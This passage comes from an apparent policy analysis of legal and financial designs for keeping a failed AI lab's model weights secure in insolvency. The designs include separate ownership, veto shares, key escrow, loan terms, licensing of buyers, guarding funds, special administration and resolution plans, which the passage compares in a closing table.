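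A clause could use a trigger other than insolvency, such as failing two security audits in a row. The anti-deprivation rule does not apply if a company loses property for another reason, and the American sections cover only financial triggers. "Less than three months' cash" would count as a financial trigger, but a failed audit should not. The safety body would still have to act before the lab failed, because the automatic stay would block the transfer after an American filing. In England, the Court of Appeal has suggested that no trigger works once bankruptcy has begun, but the Supreme Court left that point open.

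### Weights that the lab never owns

A separate company or trust could own the weights and license them to the lab. It might work as follows:

1. The owner pays the lab to train the model and owns the weights from the first training run.
2. The lab receives a licence to run the model and sell access to it. The licence forbids publication, and forbids transfer to anyone the owner has not approved.
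3. The owner keeps part of the decryption key, so the lab cannot export the weights alone.
4. If the lab fails, the office-holder can sell its equipment, software and customer contracts, but not the weights.

The restrictions in this arrangement apply from the first day, so they do not depend on an insolvency trigger. The estate gets only the limited licence that the lab had. Baker Donelson notes that generative AI businesses often license their underlying model from another company, so the structure is familiar. The suggestion that it could keep a frontier model safe is an inference from that commercial practice.

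The owner should not rely on cancelling the licence when the lab fails, because the law may prevent it. In *Belmont Park*, Lord Collins accepted that a licence of intellectual property can validly end on the licensee's bankruptcy. But section 233B of the Insolvency Act, added by the *Corporate Insolvency and Governance Act 2020*, stops suppliers from ending a contract because the customer has become insolvent. Taylor Wessing's *IP licensing and insolvency reform* quotes the government as intending this to cover software and patent licences, though the law firm thinks the scope is unclear. If the section applies, the owner also loses any unused right to cancel for an earlier breach, according to Wright Hassall's *Corporate Insolvency and Governance Act 2020 imposes significant changes on supply contracts*. A standing ban on transfer or publication does not require the owner to cancel the licence.

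Under the strict reading of section 365(c)(1) of the US Bankruptcy Code that applies in Delaware, the lab might lose the licence even if it planned to reorganise and stay in business, which may be more protection than the owner wants. The owner could prevent this by agreeing in advance that the lab may keep the licence in Chapter 11 but may not transfer it.

The lab's lenders and other creditors bear most of the cost, because they can no longer count on selling the weights. They may therefore try to undo the arrangement, and their best argument is that the lab gave away something valuable. Suppose a lab has already trained a model worth $3 billion. If it transfers the weights to a trust in return for a licence worth $2.4 billion, the creditors could call the $600 million difference a gift.

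A US bankruptcy trustee can reverse a transfer made in the two years before the filing if the company received too little for it and was insolvent or short of capital at the time. State laws often allow four years. In England, section 423 of the Insolvency Act can reach older transfers and does not require the company to have been insolvent, but whoever brings the claim must show that the company meant to put assets beyond creditors' reach. Mondaq's *Supreme Court confirms wide meaning of transactions defrauding creditors* describes a 2025 ruling, involving a man who had arranged for a property to pass to his son, that section 423 can cover assets the debtor does not personally own. Spencer West's *Supreme Court Rejects Ownership Defence in Undervalue Transaction Transfers* explains that the section applies when debtors make a company they control give up its assets, so a parent company could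 not avoid section 423 by having a subsidiary give the weights away.

The best time to set up a separate owner is therefore before the model exists, while the lab has plenty of money. It would help if investors funded the owner directly and the owner then paid for training, because the source of the money mattered in *Belmont Park*. The lab and the owner also need separate managers, accounts and records. If they mixed their money and ignored their legal separation, an American court could treat them as one estate.

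Restrictions are harder to keep in force on improved versions of a model, because a lab's promise to hand over every later model is a contract, which an insolvency office-holder may be able to reject. If the office-holder does reject it, a model that the lab retrained during its bankruptcy might belong partly to the estate, although nobody could use it without permission to use the original weights it contains.

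The owner might also become insolvent. Knapper, Thorn and colleagues (2026) warn that someone who buys intellectual property from an insolvent English licensor may take it free of an unregistered licence if they buy in good faith and without knowing of the licence. The lab could then lose its model to a buyer with no interest in safety. A separate owner should therefore have no other business and no debts. Neither Anthropic's trust nor the OpenAI Foundation gives this kind of protection, because their main power is to choose directors.

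### Veto shares

A veto share, often called a golden share, lets its holder block certain decisions without owning much of the company. European governments that privatised utilities, telecoms operators and defence companies often kept a single share that let them veto mergers or appoint directors, according to the corporate-governance research network ECGI (2026). The United States took a golden share in U.S. Steel when it approved the company's sale to Nippon Steel. American Action Forum's *AI Brought to You by the Feds* reports that the Trump administration has also talked to OpenAI about a government stake.

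A safety body with such a share could block a sale of the weights while the lab was solvent, at little direct cost to anyone. Insolvency would remove most of this power, because an office-holder can usually sell the weights without a shareholder vote.

The holder might try to stop the lab from filing for bankruptcy at all. American courts disagree about whether this is possible, as Jones Day's *Delaware Bankruptcy Court Rules That Bankruptcy Blocking Right in Debtor's Corporate Charter* (2020) explains:

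- In *Intervention Energy* (2016), a Delaware bankruptcy court refused to enforce a veto held by a lender. Haynes Boone's *The Fifth Circuit Is Asked to Consider the Validity* quotes the judge's reasons, which included that the holder was mainly a creditor and owed no duty to anyone but itself.
- In *Franchise Services* (2018), the Fifth Circuit allowed a genuine shareholder to block a filing even though it was also a creditor. JD Supra calls the grounds narrow, because the court did not decide whether a creditor's veto share is generally valid.
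- In *Pace Industries* (2020), another Delaware judge refused to let a minority shareholder block a filing. According to the law firm Proskauer, she suggested that a blocking right might even give the shareholder a fiduciary duty.

A safety body is not a lender, so *Intervention Energy* does not directly prevent it from holding a veto over a bankruptcy filing. But a duty to the company or its creditors could prevent it from using the veto for the public's benefit. Blocking the filing might also make things worse, because without an automatic stay, a lender could foreclose on the weights and sell them with no judge involved. A veto is more useful in a separate company that owns the weights, because that company need not enter insolvency when the lab does.

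### Escrow

In a technology escrow, an independent agent holds a copy of a supplier's product and releases it to the customer if the supplier stops supporting it. Contreras (2022), in *Bankruptcy and Insolvency Issues*, lists escrow as one way to protect licensees. Security Frontier's *AI Exit Clauses and Model-Weight Escrow* recommends that business customers ask for quarterly deposits of the models customised for them.

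Ordinary escrow would be unsuitable for a dangerous model because it creates another copy of the weights and releases it when the lab fails, which is when the lab is least able to supervise the recipient. Section 365(n) of the Bankruptcy Code supports this release, since a trustee may not interfere with a licensee's contractual right to obtain the licensed technology from another party.

A lab could instead deposit part of the decryption key. The agent would supply its part only for an approved use and would keep a record of each request. The lab would pay a fee, probably small compared with the cost of guarding the model. Departing staff would find it harder to steal the model, because they would need the agent's part of the key.

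The key agent could delay an office-holder but probably not stop one. Section 542 of the Bankruptcy Code requires people who hold estate property to hand it over, and if the lab owned the weights, a court would probably order the agent to cooperate. A term telling the agent to destroy its key on the lab's bankruptcy would be another insolvency trigger. An agent that obeyed the term after the filing would destroy the creditors' asset and could be liable for the loss. A separate owner could give the agent more reliable instructions, because the weights would not belong to the estate.

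### Loan terms

*Who Can Say No?* (2026) proposes that funders, insurers, cloud providers and customers should make outside supervision a condition of dealing with a frontier lab. A lender could go further and promise that, after a default, it would sell the weights only to a buyer that met agreed security standards and accepted a ban on publishing the weights. This last idea is an inference from the proposal and from ordinary secured lending.

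Section 9-603 of the Uniform Commercial Code lets a borrower and lender agree in advance on standards for a foreclosure sale, as long as the standards are not manifestly unreasonable. A lender that followed them would be better protected if the borrower later complained about the price.

The lender's promise has an advantage over most of the lab's own promises, because the lender is solvent and the lab's bankruptcy does not release the lender from its promise. But the lab's trustee might waive the promise for a higher price. The contract should therefore let an independent safety body enforce the promise, and should bind anyone who buys the loan.

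In a bankruptcy sale, the lender's promise to refuse unsafe buyers helps only if the trustee needs the lender's consent. The trustee may need it to sell free of the lender's security when a bid is too low to repay the secured debts. The lender can then block the sale, unless the trustee finds another ground under section 363(f). If the bid is high enough to repay every secured lender, the trustee does not need consent, so the promise gives the least protection for the models that are most attractive to buyers.

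The lab pays for the restriction through a higher interest rate. Suppose it borrows $1 billion against a model that would sell for $1 billion if anyone could buy it, but only $700 million if the buyer had to be qualified. With a 10% chance of default each year, the restriction costs the lender an expected $30 million a year. The lender would want about three percentage points more interest, or would lend less.

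*Who Can Say No?* concludes that durable oversight needs a statute, because a lab bound only by contract could withdraw, restructure or move its work elsewhere if it faced a costly stop.

### Licensing the buyer

Nuclear law shows how a regulator can control who owns something dangerous. Under section 184 of the Atomic Energy Act, nobody can transfer a reactor licence, or control of the company that holds it, without the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's written consent. The commission checks whether the new owner has the technical skill and money to run the plant safely. Lenders may take a reactor as collateral, but they need the commission's approval to take possession of it.

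These rules have worked in a large bankruptcy. FirstEnergy Solutions, which owned nuclear plants in Ohio and Pennsylvania, filed for Chapter 11 in March 2018. Its creditors agreed a plan that gave them most of the reorganised company, but the plan could not take effect until the commission approved the change of control. The commission approved it in December 2019, and the new company took over in February 2020, with the plants running throughout.

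A similar AI law could forbid anyone to acquire the weights of a listed model without a licence. It should cover sales of the company's shares as well as of the weights themselves, to avoid the gap that 23andMe's restructuring revealed. It should also cover foreclosure, leases and copies for licensees. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) discusses nuclear, drug and aviation approval as templates for licensing AI before deployment. It concludes that the First Amendment's protection of free speech probably covers a model's algorithms but not its weights. The proposal here to license later owners is an inference from the nuclear rules.

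A court could not easily undo this design, because the restriction applies whether or not the owner is solvent and so takes nothing away on bankruptcy. The office-holder receives an asset that only licensed buyers can acquire, and even a free-and-clear sale does not exempt the buyer from regulation.

The delay would be costly, however. FirstEnergy's case took almost two years. In the earlier example, where a closed model lost its lead over a year, a six-month wait eliminated three-quarters of its value. An AI regulator would need to decide within weeks, perhaps by approving likely buyers before any lab failed.

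### A fund for guarding or deleting the model

Reactor owners must also show that they can pay to dismantle their plants. Many do this by paying into a decommissioning trust, which keeps the money apart from the owner's other assets and outside the owner's control. Creditors cannot take money that the trust needs for the clean-up.

A lab could use the same method to pay for guarding or deleting a model after the lab fails. Suppose five years of secure storage would cost $20 million a year. The lab could build up the $100 million by paying $25 million a year into a fund for four years. For the earlier lab, this would take less than 3% of its $900 million in revenue. The fund could return any surplus to creditors once the regulator confirmed that the model was safe or deleted.

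A lab can do part of this without a new law by creating a trust voluntarily. But payments made shortly before a bankruptcy would be easier to challenge if no statute required them. A compulsory fund avoids that problem and stops careful labs from bearing a cost that their competitors escape. The payments should begin when training begins. Alberta's deposit rule for oil companies depended on a financial rating, which fell too late for the rule to help with Redwater.

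A fund matters most if the model itself causes the failure. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) estimated that a sudden liability of about $20 billion would bankrupt most frontier AI startups and leave victims only partly compensated. The estimate no longer applies to Anthropic, which has well over $100 billion in cash, but it still applies to smaller labs. After such a disaster, compensation for victims and spending on security would have to come from the same assets unless the lab had already set money aside.

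### Special administration

Britain replaces ordinary administration with a special procedure for some essential businesses. For a large energy supplier, the administrator's objective is to keep energy flowing at the lowest reasonable cost until someone rescues the company or takes over its customers. Only the government or the energy regulator can apply for the procedure, and the government can lend the company money.

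Bulb, which supplied energy to about 1.5 million households, entered special administration in November 2021. The administrators kept it running and transferred its customers to Octopus Energy in December 2022. Estimates of the cost to the public varied widely with the price of gas. The Office for Budget Responsibility, the government's independent forecaster, put it at £6.5 billion in November 2022, but the National Audit Office reported in March 2023 that the government expected to recover all but £246 million. Octopus finished repaying almost £3 billion of support in 2024.

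A special administration for AI labs could make the security of dangerous weights the administrator's first objective, ahead of the creditors' return. The administrator could then refuse a higher bid from a careless buyer without having to justify the refusal on commercial grounds. Such a regime would need legislation, and its effect here is inferred from the energy rules.

The United States has a partial precedent in its rules for bankrupt railroads. Section 1165 of the Bankruptcy Code requires the court and the trustee to consider the public interest as well as the interests of the company, its creditors and its shareholders. Congress could add a similar provision for companies that hold listed AI models. A trustee would then have authority to consider safety, but would not have to put it first.

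An AI lab's administration could cost much less than Bulb's. Bulb had to keep buying gas for its customers, often for more than they paid, but an AI lab's administrator could switch off a chatbot and keep the weights in secure storage. The cost would rise if hospitals, banks or government departments depended on the service, because the administrator might have to run expensive computers for months.

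Other proposals would put the failed company's work in public hands. Schneier on Security's *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (2026) argues for turning failed AI companies into national laboratories under democratic control. To prepare for a possible AI crash, the think tank New Consensus proposes converting failed institutions that the financial system depends on into public utilities. Either plan would avoid an auction of the weights, but a government could still use a model dangerously or publish it.

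### Resolution plans

After the 2008 financial crisis, Congress required the largest American banks to write "living wills", plans for how they could fail without bringing down others. Regulators can reject an inadequate plan, demand more capital and eventually order a bank to sell parts of its business.

A lab's plan could identify every copy of its weights, name the people who hold the keys, and estimate the cost of keeping the weights and keys secure for six months. It could also list buyers whose security has already been checked and models that the lab would delete. Most of the work of the first two weeks of an insolvency would then be done in advance. A lab could write such a plan now with some staff time. The argument for requiring one by law would rest on an analogy with banking.

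Banks' experience with resolution plans gives reasons for caution. The plans do not bind a bankruptcy court, and the authorities made little use of them during the bank failures of March 2023. Regulators are now moving to loosen the rules. In January 2026, the head of the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency suggested that some of the requirements could end (Hill, 2026, *OCC's Gould Takes Aim At Resolution Planning 'Industry'*). In June, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation proposed raising its asset threshold for requiring plans from $50 billion to $100 billion (Roland, 2026, *US FDIC proposes easing of bank resolution plan requirements*).

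Regulators could not simply extend the existing system to AI. A government council can bring non-banks into it by designating them as systemically important, but only if they are mainly financial businesses. The council also wants to make designation harder, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Seeks to Make It Harder to Label Non-Banks ‘Too-Big-To-Fail’* (2026).

Section 365(o) of the Bankruptcy Code is a stronger banking precedent. Some companies that own banks promise a federal regulator that they will keep the bank's capital at a certain level. If such a company enters Chapter 11, it must immediately make up any shortfall, and claims for later breaches have priority. Congress could extend this treatment to a lab's promise to a federal regulator to maintain its access controls. The security section of a resolution plan would then bind the office-holder, who could not reject it or treat it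 as an ordinary debt.

### An ombudsman for AI safety

An AI safety ombudsman, with the same advisory role as the consumer privacy ombudsman, could examine the lab's test results, the bidders' security and their plans for the model. The estate would pay for this review. A $1 million review would equal 0.1% of the price of a $1 billion model but 10% of the price of a $10 million one, so the law might limit appointments to models above some level of capability.

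The ombudsman would be most useful for conditions that bidders might accept if somebody proposed them early. Jones wanted the Character.AI sale to wait until the court understood how the company had built its models. An ombudsman appointed soon enough could investigate that during preparations for the auction. The U.S. Trustee asked for a privacy ombudsman on 27 October 2026, and three days later the judge encouraged the company to consider one but did not require it, according to *Character.AI's bankruptcy sale and the handling of user chats* (2026). The appointment came only 13 days before the auction, which was too late for that work. A statute could require an appointment within a week of filing and give the ombudsman access to sealed documents.

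Existing law offers a substitute in some Chapter 11 cases. Under section 1104(c), a creditor or the U.S. Trustee can ask the court to have an independent examiner investigate the company. In the FTX bankruptcy, the Third Circuit held in 2024 that the court must grant this request if certain unsecured debts exceed $5 million. The court decides what the examiner investigates, so whoever makes the request would have to persuade the court that the model's dangers were relevant to the case.

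### Objections and replies

Restrictions make finance more expensive, particularly for small labs that have little except their weights to offer a lender. A founder might reasonably say that a three-point increase in interest rates could cause the insolvency the restrictions were meant to prepare for. Narrow rules reduce this cost. If they covered only models that had shown dangerous abilities in tests, a lab could still borrow freely against its other models. Lenders could also estimate the cost of a published security standard more easily than the risk of an emergency government order.

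Having fewer qualified buyers would increase market concentration. The companies best able to protect a frontier model are mostly the failed lab's competitors, so a safety rule could let the largest of them buy the model cheaply. A regulator could reduce this advantage by judging bidders on the security they will have at closing, including rented facilities, rather than on whether they already run a frontier lab. Competition authorities could still block the deal. In some cases the only choices might be a dominant buyer, a public custodian or deletion, and creditors would recover little from deletion.

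Critics of state control can point to 2026, when the government took Fable offline and, according to Hyperdimensional's AI policy essay *What Should Be Done*, no one knew what a company had to do to get a model approved. Bidders could not factor such unclear requirements into their offers. R Street Institute's *The Siren Song of the Golden Share* argues that government ownership of technology companies has reliably led to stagnation and cronyism. Published criteria, a short deadline for decisions and written reasons would do more to clarify the approval process than to prevent stagnation and cronyism. They would still make it harder, though not impossible, for officials to favour a friendly bidder.

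The Cato Institute (2026) argues that Senator Bernie Sanders's proposal to give the public half the stock of major AI companies would unconstitutionally take private property without compensation. Requiring buyers to be licensed is less open to this objection, because the owner keeps the weights and can sell them to anyone who qualifies. A law that gave an insolvent lab's weights to the government without compensation would be open to the same objection, since *Monsanto* recognised trade secrets as property that the Constitution protects.

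Special administration could also become a bailout. Frazier warns in *Is AI Too Big to Fail?* against letting labs become so essential that the public pays for their mistakes. Lenders that expected a rescue would charge too little for risk. The government could limit this by paying only to secure the weights, recovering its money before other creditors, and leaving shareholders with nothing. An industry levy could cover any shortfall. These limits would be hard to keep if millions of people relied on the failed lab's service, so before a lab fails, its customers need a way to switch to another model.

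### The designs compared

| Design | What it can preserve | Does it need new law? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handover triggered by insolvency | Little, except perhaps a fair-price sale in England | Yes, from Congress in the United States | Creditors can usually defeat it |
| Separate owner | Bans on publication and transfer | No | Courts can reverse a late or underpaid transfer, and the owner may fail |
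| Veto share | Restrictions while the lab is solvent | No | An office-holder can sell without the holder's vote |
| Key escrow | A check on secret copying | No | A court can order the agent to hand over its part of the key |
| Loan terms | The choice of buyer in a foreclosure | No | They bind the lender, not the estate |
| Licensing of buyers | The choice of buyer in any sale | Yes | Delay, few buyers and official discretion |
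| Guarding fund | Money for access controls or deletion | Only to make it compulsory | It may be too small, or start too late |
| Special administration | Access controls during the insolvency, and a safe sale | Yes | The public may have to pay |
| Resolution plan | Knowledge of copies, keys and costs | Only to make it compulsory or binding | It does not bind a court without a rule like section 365(o) |
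| Safety ombudsman | Independent evidence about the model and its buyers | Yes, though an examiner may be available now | The judge can ignore the advice |
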